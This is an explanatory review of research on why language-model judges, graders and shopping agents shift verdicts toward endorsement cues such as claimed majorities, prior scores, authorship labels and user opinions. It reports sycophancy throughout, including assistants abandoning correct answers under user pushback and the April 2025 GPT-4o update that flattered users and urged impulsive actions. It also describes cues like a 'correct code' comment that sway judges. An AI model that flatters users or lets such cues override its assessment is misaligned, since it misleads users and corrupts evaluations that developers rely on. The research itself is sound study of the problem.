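# Why language models follow endorsements when they evaluate: sycophancy, evidence or copying

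## What it means for a model to follow endorsements

Language models grade essays, recommend products and choose between answers that other models have written. When told in the prompt that an expert, a majority or the user favours one option, they often shift their verdict toward it, even though the option itself hasn't changed. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because training has made the models agreeable, because the models treat an endorsement as evidence of quality, or because they simply copy claims in the prompt.

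In one example from *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo which of two descriptions of the taste of fresh bread was better. Answer A was two sentences long and opened with a disclaimer that an AI cannot taste. Answer B was longer and mentioned butter, aroma and texture. The model chose A. When the researchers sent the same answers again with the added line "70% of people believe that Assistant B's answer is better in this question", it chose B, citing the evaluation criteria and "general consensus".

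GPT-4-Turbo was acting here as a model judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, often in place of human raters. Some judges read a single answer and return a number. Ye and colleagues had judges score answers from 1 to 10, with a reference answer worth an 8 for comparison. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Most experiments on endorsements use pairs, because the score for a single answer shifts easily with context when there is no reference answer. The pairwise prompt lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Developers use judges' results to rank models and as rewards in training, so a judge's biases can end up in other models.

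An endorsement cue is a statement in the prompt that some person, group or system favours an option, with no new facts about the option. "An expert chose B" is an endorsement cue, but "B cites a clinical trial" is not, because it describes B. A popularity cue is an endorsement cue that gives a count or share. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) told judges that 85% of people believed one system to be better. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) covers shopping recommendations, where the cue is a sentence at the end of a product description, ranging from "A popular choice" to a claim of 100,000 customers. Authorship labels are similar, but they identify who wrote a response rather than who favours it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told judges that a human expert had written a response,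 which may give it the same kind of credibility as an endorsement.

A model follows an endorsement when its judgement shifts toward the endorsed option even though the option itself is unchanged. The shift can be a reversed verdict, an extra point on a score, or a rise in probability from 0.6 to 0.7 that leaves the verdict the same.

The definition leaves open whether the shift is a mistake, though much of the literature assumes that it is. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark whose added cues don't change the quality of the answers, and infers that any shift in preference must be bias. This inference seems hasty, because a sensible estimate of quality can change while the quality stays the same, as when someone hears a second opinion. But people usually consult a judge to get an independent opinion, and a judge that repeats the result of a poll adds no information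 to it. Whether following endorsements is a fault depends partly on what the judge is used for and partly on what causes the behavior.

### How a cue experiment works

Ye and colleagues write a judge's prompt as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is an instruction, Q is a question, and R₁ and R₂ are two responses. The judge returns a verdict y. The experimenter then adds a cue and records the new verdict ŷ. A difference between y and ŷ can be attributed to the cue only if nothing else changed.

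Endorsement cues are easier to isolate than tone, because they can be added without changing the wording of the answers. Testing whether judges dislike an angry tone requires rewriting an answer angrily, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, warn that such rewrites may also make the answer less clear. Other changes to the prompt can still alter verdicts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge assessed the same 300 conversations under two prompts that differed only in the output format and in an instruction to reason first, and 24 of its verdicts changed. An experimenter who added a cue and edited the instructions at the same time would mistakenly count changes like these as endorsement-following.

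The order of the answers matters because some judges favour whichever comes first, and others whichever comes second. In the dataset of Ye and colleagues, the better answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues reused the data but put the better answer first in only half of the items, and Koo and colleagues ran every pair in both orders.

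The experimenter must also decide which answer gets the cue. A judge that already prefers B cannot switch to B, so experimenters normally claim that a majority favors the weaker answer. The direction of the effect is uncertain with other cues. An invented citation might make a judge treat an answer as more credible or less, so Lukassen and colleagues tried citations on both the better and the worse answer.

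Any extra sentence might also have changed the verdict, whatever it said. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice answering, controls for this with a filler condition, in which the added sentence only notes that the question came from an evaluation set. The question, the options, their order and the targeted wrong option all stay fixed. However, the cues still differ in wording. The student is said to "guess" the answer, while the sources in the other English cues "choose" it, so a weaker effect for students could come from the word "student" or the word "guess".

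Finally, most judges generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict on a second try. This matters in the bread example, where GPT-4-Turbo's first verdict praised answer A for mentioning aroma and butter, which appear only in answer B. The model may well have preferred B's text both times and attached the wrong letter to it the first time, in which case the claimed majority did not change its preference. A single pair of verdicts is not enough to tell whether this happened.

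The remedy is a plain re-ask, which means sending the original prompt twice and counting how often the verdict changes with no cue at all. Ye and colleagues call the share of verdicts that survive a repeat the consistency rate (CR), and the share that survive the cue the robustness rate (RR). Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

They call the result the excess, meaning the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond those a repeat would have changed anyway. In the 2024 data, GPT-4-Turbo kept about 86% of its verdicts on a repeat and about 64% under a claimed majority, an excess of roughly 22 percentage points. The conventional 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were steadier, but they still changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on a repeat when the answers came from general preference data.

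Another approach is to remove the randomness, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) did this with six small open models. In this paper, a re-ask is instead a second turn in which the model sees its earlier answer and a request to double-check it. That request alone made the models abandon 10.3% of their correct answers. Six lines of neutral reminders, with no answer suggested, raised the figure to 19.7%. A study that lets a model reconsider therefore needs its own baseline, even when nothing is random.

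### Base models, preference training and sycophancy

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a forum page on which five people recommend the same camera, it may add a sixth recommendation, because that is a plausible way to continue the page. Its training rewards sound opinions about cameras only insofar as they help predict what people write. Lukassen and colleagues note that text generators are an indirect tool for judging because they are trained to continue text, not to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct.

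Preference training turns a base model into an assistant by pushing it toward responses that people prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is typically a language model that returns a single score instead of text. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With either method, the assistant can learn to agree with people if raters prefer agreement.

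A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user instead of being accurate or giving its own assessment. An example is giving an essay a higher mark once the user claims to have written it. Hu and Qu use the term only for deference to the user and treat shifts toward the views of peers and other sources separately. By this distinction, "I prefer B" is the user's view, while "90% of people prefer B" describes the views of strangers. Sycophancy can explain why a model follows the strangers only with a further assumption, perhaps that the habit of agreeing with users extends to everyone, or that the model treats the statistic as a hint about what the user would like to hear.

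### Informational influence, normative influence and mimicry

Psychologists have studied the same puzzle in people. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) had 123 students match the lengths of lines aloud after accomplices had unanimously given wrong answers. The students accepted the wrong answer in 36.8% of these judgements, compared with an error rate below 1% without pressure. About a quarter of the students never went along with the accomplices.

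In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard argued in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that two different processes could produce such results. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another". People go along to gain approval or to avoid conflict and ridicule. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, but a person can voice agreement without believing it, or believe an opponent without wanting to agree.

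To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard varied the social setting and kept the lines the same. Students who sat face to face with the accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group, while those who pressed buttons behind partitions made 5.92. Errors behind the partitions rose to 12.47 when the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest mistakes. These differences point to normative influence. But even the anonymous students with no prize at stake made far more errors than people judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to informational influence, because other people's eyes are usually reliable. The separation is imperfect, since many of the students behind partitions had not realised that nobody could identify them.

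They add an example in which the influence doesn't come from a person. Someone judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result. That person may well change their mind, and a desire for approval would hardly explain the change.

The human distinction assumes that a person has a social or factual reason to shift towards an endorsement. A language model could shift without either. Mimicry is repeating a stated answer or verdict without weighing how much evidence it provides. A system whose basic training is to continue text might output "B" more readily just because the prompt says that B is best. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives an example. Models favoured a safe option more when its payoff was in the currency that people had chosen. Those choices revealed nothing about which currency the people liked, so a model using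 them as evidence should have ignored them. However, the models may have tried to use the choices as evidence and reasoned badly, which is hard to tell from copying from the outside.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The first explanation is that preference training taught models to please people, and an endorsement shows them what to agree with. If so, an endorsement from a stranger who will never learn the verdict should shift it less than one from the user, or from someone who will see the verdict or can reward or punish the model for it.

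On the evidence account, models have learned that what others favour is often good, and they adjust their estimates to match. More reliable endorsements should therefore shift those estimates more. Endorsers who have examined the options should count for more than endorsers who are guessing, and ten independent opinions should count for more than one opinion repeated ten times. Deutsch and Gerard made a related prediction about people, though they had no data on it. They predicted that the less certain a person is that others are right, the weaker those others' informational influence will be.

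According to the copying account, a model is more likely to output an option that the prompt asserts, regardless of whether the assertion is good evidence. Only the asserted text should matter, including its wording, its position and how often it appears. Hu and Qu test this by deleting the speaker, so that "Person 1: The answer is B" becomes "The answer is B". The speaker-free floor is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when it sees this bare version.

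These predictions overlap in places. A model that weighs evidence might also change its verdict in response to a bare assertion, if it has learned that statements in prompts are mostly true, and Hu and Qu lean toward this kind of interpretation. Finding that close calls flip more easily than confident verdicts also does little to distinguish the explanations, because almost any influence would flip a close call.

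The explanations can also all be partly true of one model. When Asch interviewed his students, some said they had concluded that the group was right and they were wrong, while others said they had yielded so as not to spoil his results. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for the same mixture in six models by having them vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple. Four models followed their peers more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. The same four models and a fifth followed their peers more often when the peers had inspected the room.

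## How far endorsements move automated evaluators

Early tests of endorsement cues on model judges reported very large effects. For CoBBLEr, a 2023 benchmark of six judging biases, Koo and colleagues collected answers to 50 questions and had 16 models judge them in pairs. The bandwagon test added a line below the answers claiming that 85% of people believed one system was better. ChatGPT chose the system named in that line in 86% of comparisons, and ten of the 16 models did so in more than 70%. Koo and colleagues give 25% as the score for random picking, apparently because a pair counts only when the judge picks the named system in both orders of the answers. Human raters who saw the same kind of claim scored 47%.

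These figures count all agreement with the claimed majority, including cases where the judge would have chosen the named answer anyway because it was better. Koo and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of little bias, but a judge that ignored the claim should still have agreed with it sometimes, so GPT-4's score of zero is hard to interpret. GPT-4 returned a valid verdict in 99% of cases, so it seems to have been biased against the system that the majority supposedly preferred. LLaMA also scored zero, because only 3% of its replies contained a valid verdict.

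In a further check, the added line said that 0% of people preferred the named system. ChatGPT and Cohere went from choosing that system more than 80% of the time to never choosing it, so they at least used the number. The rate for Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, fell only from 81% to 79%. Koo and colleagues suggest that it responded to the phrase about people believing a system is better and ignored the statistic. InstructGPT and Alpaca were in between, and still chose the named system more than half the time.

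CALM, a set of twelve bias tests that Ye and colleagues published in 2024, came closer to measuring a shift because it includes verdicts given without the cue and a repeat of the same question with no cue added. GPT-4-Turbo's excess of roughly 22 percentage points comes from CALM's bandwagon test.

### Claimed majorities and the judges of 2026

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests on seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models (TDMs). A TDM reads a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each, without writing text. Most TDMs are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. They are much cheaper than judges that write explanations, so they may soon make a large share of automated judgements. For the bandwagon test, the researchers used 439 pairs of answers and claimed that a majority of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% favoured the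 worse answer.

The claimed majority changed 27 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the TDM Clef, 26 for Perplexity Decider and 20 for Jev, but only 4 for Tev1 and 3 for Solar Decide. Among the language-model judges, it changed 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3 for GPT-4o and between 1 and 6 for each of the five judges from 2026. An irrelevant note saying that one assistant identifies as a software engineer changed at most 2 of 100 verdicts for those five judges. The effect of a claimed majority on current judges is therefore small but probably not zero, since all five moved toward the endorsed answer, by 1 to 9 percentage points.

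Perplexity Decider and Clef, both TDMs, derive from Qwen3.8-27B, which was one of the 2026 judges and changed only 6 of 100 verdicts. Something in the step from judge to TDM made the effect four times as large, so better models have not necessarily outgrown it. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way of reading off the verdict, but their design can't separate these.

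For Clef, much of the effect depends on the layout of the prompt. In the main format, the claim followed the two answers in one block of text, and it raised Clef's probability for the endorsed answer by 0.26 on average. When each part of the prompt had its own labelled field, with the claim in a field called "note", the same words raised that probability by 0.07. The change in layout made much less difference for Perplexity Decider, where the increase went from 0.19 to 0.16, and for Jev, where it went from 0.17 to 0.20.

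Counts of changed verdicts also leave out part of the effect. In several tests, including the bandwagon test, the median TDM's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. Such shifts matter if the developer uses the probability as a reward in training, but not if the developer only wants to know which answer won. Verdicts that change tend to be close calls. Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

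### Why a majority attracts and a citation repels

CALM's authority test seems to contradict the bandwagon test. The table uses data from Lukassen and colleagues to show the change, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue. In every column, a plus sign means that the judge chose that answer more often when it had the cue.

| Judge | Claimed majority for the worse answer | Invented citation on the worse answer | Invented citation on the better answer |
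|---|---|---|---|
| Clef (TDM) | +27 | −17 | −34 |
| Perplexity Decider (TDM) | +26 | −16 | −38 |
| Jev (TDM) | +22 | −13 | −30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +17 | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +1 | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +8 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +7 | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +9 | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +5 | −22 | −36 |

The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that judges follow crowds and distrust experts, because the two cues differ in kind. The authority cue is a book reference, web address or quotation that GPT-4-Turbo made up and the experimenters appended to the answer itself. It isn't an endorsement, since no expert compares the answers or favours either of them. The claim about the majority is presented separately and leaves the text of the answers unchanged.

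Some of the citations are also absurd. One answer, about a young bird leaving its parents, ends with an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela saying that the bird's departure beautifully captures the essence of autonomy. A judge that marks this answer down may be responding to the fabrication. The TDMs disfavored quotations more than invented books or web addresses, which fits this reading. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether judges are wrong to disfavor them.

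This distrust can make a judge look more or less accurate, depending on which answer has the citation. The median TDM chose the better answer in 66% of the original prompts, 81% when the worse answer had a citation, and 41% when the better answer had one. CALM's examples put citations only on the worse answer, so a judge that distrusts citations appears robust or even unusually accurate. Ye and colleagues had reported that judges trust citations, but in the new study only GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The older data is also flawed, because most citations in CALM's public file belong to a different question from the one they accompany.

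### Experts, beginners and "correct code"

Code allows a cleaner test of authority, because a comment at the top of a program doesn't affect what the program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They removed all existing comments, added one of their own and asked a judge whether the program solved the task. If a comment makes the judge more likely to approve programs, its accuracy rises on the correct ones and falls on the incorrect ones.

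A comment crediting an expert developer changed the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B by at most 4.5 percentage points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, and did not consistently make them more likely to approve the code. Comments saying that a beginner had written the code had a clearer effect on some models. Claude-3.5-Sonnet recognised 67% of the correct JavaScript programs without a comment and 48% with a beginner comment. These comments had little effect on Llama-3.1-70B.

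The comment "correct code" had a far larger effect than either, so an assertion attributed to no one swayed the models more than one attributed to an expert. With it, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on correct Python programs rose from 49% to 83%, while its accuracy on incorrect ones fell from 84% to 58%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet shifted in the same way by 15 to 19 points in all four languages.

This looks like support for the copying account, but the two comments also differ in content. "Correct code" directly answers the judge's question, and it could be a note from someone who ran the program. The expert comment only identifies an author, like the labels that Marioriyad and colleagues tested, and expert programmers do submit wrong solutions. A judge that weighed evidence might reasonably discount authorship when it can read the code. Believing an unsigned comment that any author could have written would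 be harder to justify.

Endorsements of code can also backfire. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges 5,352 pairs of good and bad responses from three coding tasks: writing code, repairing code and writing tests. They attached a favourable note to the first response and compared the results when that response was right with the results when it was wrong. This comparison separates attraction from improved judgement, because a note that attracts the judge raises accuracy when the first response is right but lowers it when that response is wrong.

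One note said that the first response followed a standard expert handbook and that the second took a "non-canonical approach". On the code-writing task, the note raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 61% to 78% when the first response was right and lowered it from 44% to 24% when the second was right. The judge's choices shifted toward the endorsed response, but the note also cast doubt on the other one, so the praise may not explain the whole shift.

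A note about popularity tended to have the opposite effect, moving the same judge away from the endorsed response. It said that 90% of developers in an earlier pilot had preferred the first response's style. On the test-writing task, the judge's accuracy fell from 62% to 52% when the endorsed response was right and rose from 38% to 51% when it was wrong. The effect was weaker on the code-writing task, and on code repair the judge became slightly less accurate in both cases. A GPT model that Zhao and colleagues tested also lost 5 to 15 points under the popularity note, but they tested it only when the endorsed response was correct, so its losses could reflect general distraction.

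One possible reason is the word "style". Developers' taste in style is weak evidence of whether a program passes its tests, and a judge may take praise for style as a hint that there was nothing better to praise. This explanation is uncertain, partly because Zhao and colleagues also describe the cue as "80% of reviewers prefer A", which is a more direct endorsement. Results from small models are also hard to interpret. A general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, compared with 99% for the coding model, so the general-purpose configuration's accuracy figures cover only that 44%.

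### Earlier scores

A previous judge's score resembles an endorsement if it is high and disapproval if it is low. Such scores easily end up in a prompt when an automated system grades a draft, has it revised and grades it again.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. The researchers repeated each prompt 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations across the experiment. This repetition makes the averages for these 20 texts precise, but provides little evidence of how the models would grade other texts.

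Seven of the eight models gave lower grades. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.23 and 0.27 for three others. It was below 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Even a drop of less than a point can push a text below the pass mark. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Within the Llama family, grades changed most for the smallest model and least for the middle one.

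It is less certain that the score itself caused the drop, because the prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average grade was 5.00 with none of these details, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 with all of them. Whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. If GPT-4.1 had averaged its own grade with the prior score, a 1.0 should have lowered the result much more than a 3.9. The model behaved more as if it had applied a fixed penalty for an earlier failure. On a summary of relativity, however, its grade rose by about 0.27 points for every extra point in the prior score, so the value can matter too.

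The effect was easier to interpret when Kapetanovic and colleagues replaced scores with labels. They took 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns comply with the rules, which people had sorted into three categories. For 219 of them, they told GPT-4.1 that an earlier evaluation had given a wrong label, which they had picked at random. Accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without this information, 17 switched to the wrong label in the prompt. General doubt about a revised submission would not explain why the errors matched that label so often.

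An earlier classifier had mislabelled the other 222 messages, and GPT-4.1 was tested on them with and without the classifier's actual label. It corrected 22% of the errors when it did not see the label and 11% when it did. This is a serious failure if the second judge is meant to catch the first one's mistakes. But the classifier had been right on about half of all 441 messages, which is better than guessing among three categories, so its label was in general weak evidence of the right answer. Following the label was always wrong here only because the researchers had selected the classifier's errors, which GPT-4.1 had no way to know.

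### Choosing among products

Shopping agents face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because online shops are full of other people's opinions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock marketplace called ACES and let AI agents choose products in it. The researchers randomised positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags to measure the effect of each. Agents were more likely to buy products the platform endorsed, for example with an "Overall Pick" badge, and less likely to buy those tagged "Sponsored". Like people, they also preferred better ratings and more reviews, but the strength of these preferences varied sharply between models.

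Both tags make a product stand out, so if agents were merely drawn to whatever stood out, both should have helped. Instead, agents penalized sponsored products. A sponsored tag shows that a seller paid for the placement, which is no reason to expect quality. The penalty suggests that the meaning of a tag matters to agents, although they could also have learned from human writing that people dislike advertisements.

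Filandrianos and colleagues found a similar split in *Bias Beware* (2025) when they added marketing phrases to product descriptions. Claims that a product was popular consistently made models recommend it more often, while claims that it was scarce or exclusive tended to make them recommend it less. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep and colleagues varied prices, ratings and short persuasive messages in a web shop, and all of them substantially shifted agents' choices.

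Ratings and reviews need separate treatment from badges and slogans because they usually carry information about the product. Suppose a shopper expects a typical product to deserve 4.0 stars and gives that expectation the weight of 20 reviews. A rating of 4.8 from 5 reviews should raise the estimate only to (20 × 4.0 + 5 × 4.8) / 25 = 4.16, while the same rating from 500 reviews should raise it to about 4.77. An agent that switches to the product with 500 reviews has followed other people's opinions and weighed them correctly. It would be wrong to ignore the number of reviews, or to give the slogan "A popular choice" as much weight as 500 reviews.

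Randomising the ratings, as in ACES, doesn't remove this problem. It makes the ratings unrelated to quality within the experiment, but the agent sees an ordinary shop and has good reason to treat them as it would elsewhere. The experiment measures how strongly agents respond to ratings but doesn't show how strongly they should. Adding a badge to one of two otherwise identical products isolates the endorsement better, but the buyer then loses nothing by choosing the product with the badge. To find out whether an agent gives an endorsement too much weight, the experimenter has to make the endorsed product worse or more expensive and measure how much quality or money the agent will give up for the badge.

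## The case that models follow endorsements because they were trained to please

Developers train assistants on people's approval, and people often like to hear that they are right. An assistant trained this way could learn to agree with any opinion in a prompt, including an expert's or a majority's. This explanation is attractive because each step corresponds to something developers do, and researchers have measured most of the steps separately.

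### How ratings can turn into agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a rater compares two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the error. The rater may prefer the first because they share the belief, cannot check it, or find agreement more pleasant. If raters have even a slight preference for agreement, the training data will reflect it.

The reward model then turns the raters' choices into scores. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

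P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the agreeable reply in 60% of comparisons, its best-fitting score is higher than the other reply's score by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The score is a single number, so it doesn't record whether the reply persuaded the raters or flattered them.

Finally, the developer trains the assistant to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the ideal result of this training multiplies the original probability of each reply y to a prompt x by a factor that grows with its score r, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

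π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

Here β measures how hard the developer optimises. In the simplest case, where every agreeable reply scores 0.41 more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time would agree 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5. At β = 5, a 60–40 preference for agreement among raters would therefore produce an assistant that agrees more than three times as often as it corrects.

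The effect depends heavily on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same training at β = 5 would raise that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification nearly disappears when a model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. They also show that even if corrections score higher on average, a few agreeable replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh them once the optimisation is strong enough. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

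### Agreement with users and the ratings behind it

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) introduced what became a standard test. An imaginary user describes their background and views, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The questions have no agreed answer, so the test measures how often the model's reply matches the user's view. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which reused the test, summarises the results. Agreement rose with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning from human feedback did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

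Wei and colleagues tested a case in which agreement is much harder to defend, where a user who claims to be a professor of mathematics agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446. They used Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses to written instructions. All but the smallest model rejected such sums almost every time when the prompt included no user opinion, but all of them tended to accept the sums when the user agreed with them. A professor's word is normally good evidence about mathematics, but not good enough to make this sum credible, so the result counts against the view that models weigh endorsements sensibly.

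Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from opinion questions to more ordinary tasks and tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of their tests closely resembles the experiments on model judges, with the user as the endorser. The assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and some prompts included a line such as "I really like the argument". The comments were more positive when the user said they liked the text and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

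The other tests concerned facts. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem when analysing it, although they could name the right poet when asked.

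To test whether ratings could have caused this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's published preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from those features. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen before. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, and raters favoured it, as the explanation requires. But the effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

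The reward model for Claude 2 gave similarly mixed results. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. It preferred that reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates its preference for agreement, because the bare corrections explained nothing. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the agreeing reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, but two forms declined when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies.

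In more recent data, raters' preference for agreeable replies looks less consistent, varying by dataset and topic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets, including the Anthropic collection. Raters in that collection preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. For false claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

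The gap was often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. But a model could also learn from the same data that people's claims are usually correct, and its later deference would then be closer to a judgement about evidence than to flattery.

Approval can also come from other models, which developers use as raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with model judges whose grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to raise the rate, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes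 lowered it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but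 OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

This fits the explanation well, since OpenAI added users' approval to the reward and the assistant became more agreeable. But it was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its assessment early and reported no measurement of sycophancy with the new rating signal alone. Its account also implies that the main reward signal had restrained agreement, so training on rewards can make a model more or less agreeable.

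### What newer models do

Later research extended the idea from opinions and facts to personal advice. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), measures whether a model protects the user's self-image by validating feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. Some of its questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. One test presents the same dispute from each party's side to see whether the model absolves the narrator both times, which would mean it is siding with whoever tells the story.

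Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred this. That preference suggests that ratings from ordinary users would keep rewarding affirmation.

But models have not simply become more agreeable over time. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models about 20 decisions between two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Sometimes the question was neutral, and sometimes the user said "Luna is the better choice, right?" or ended the same sentence with "maybe?". The user favored each option in turn, so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out.

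When the user added "right?", older models agreed slightly more often and newer ones much less often. The effect fell from +4 to −28 percentage points across successive GPT models and from +7 to −32 across Claude models. But "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45 models, by an average of 19.6 points compared with the neutral question.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, October 2026) extended the test to 106 models and three wordings. In every wording, nearly all models agreed more with the tentative user than with the confident one. The comparison with a neutral question was less consistent. When that question was "Should I go with Luna?", the tentative version raised agreement by only 3.6 points, while the confident one lowered it by 17. "Maybe" makes the claim weaker and so easier to accept, which could explain part of the difference.

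These results don't fit the simple view that models were trained to please, because a user who says "right?" is more obviously hoping for a yes. A defender of that view can answer that developers have trained newer models to resist this familiar way of asking for agreement without removing the underlying tendency to please. One of Parikh's further tests supports this answer. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points. It rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that had resisted "right?" most strongly.

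The user endorsed a name by saying "I've settled on Luna", and the models clearly followed that endorsement. But on matters of taste, the user's preference is also evidence, since the best name for a cat is partly the one its owner likes. We would therefore expect a model that weighed evidence to agree more as well.

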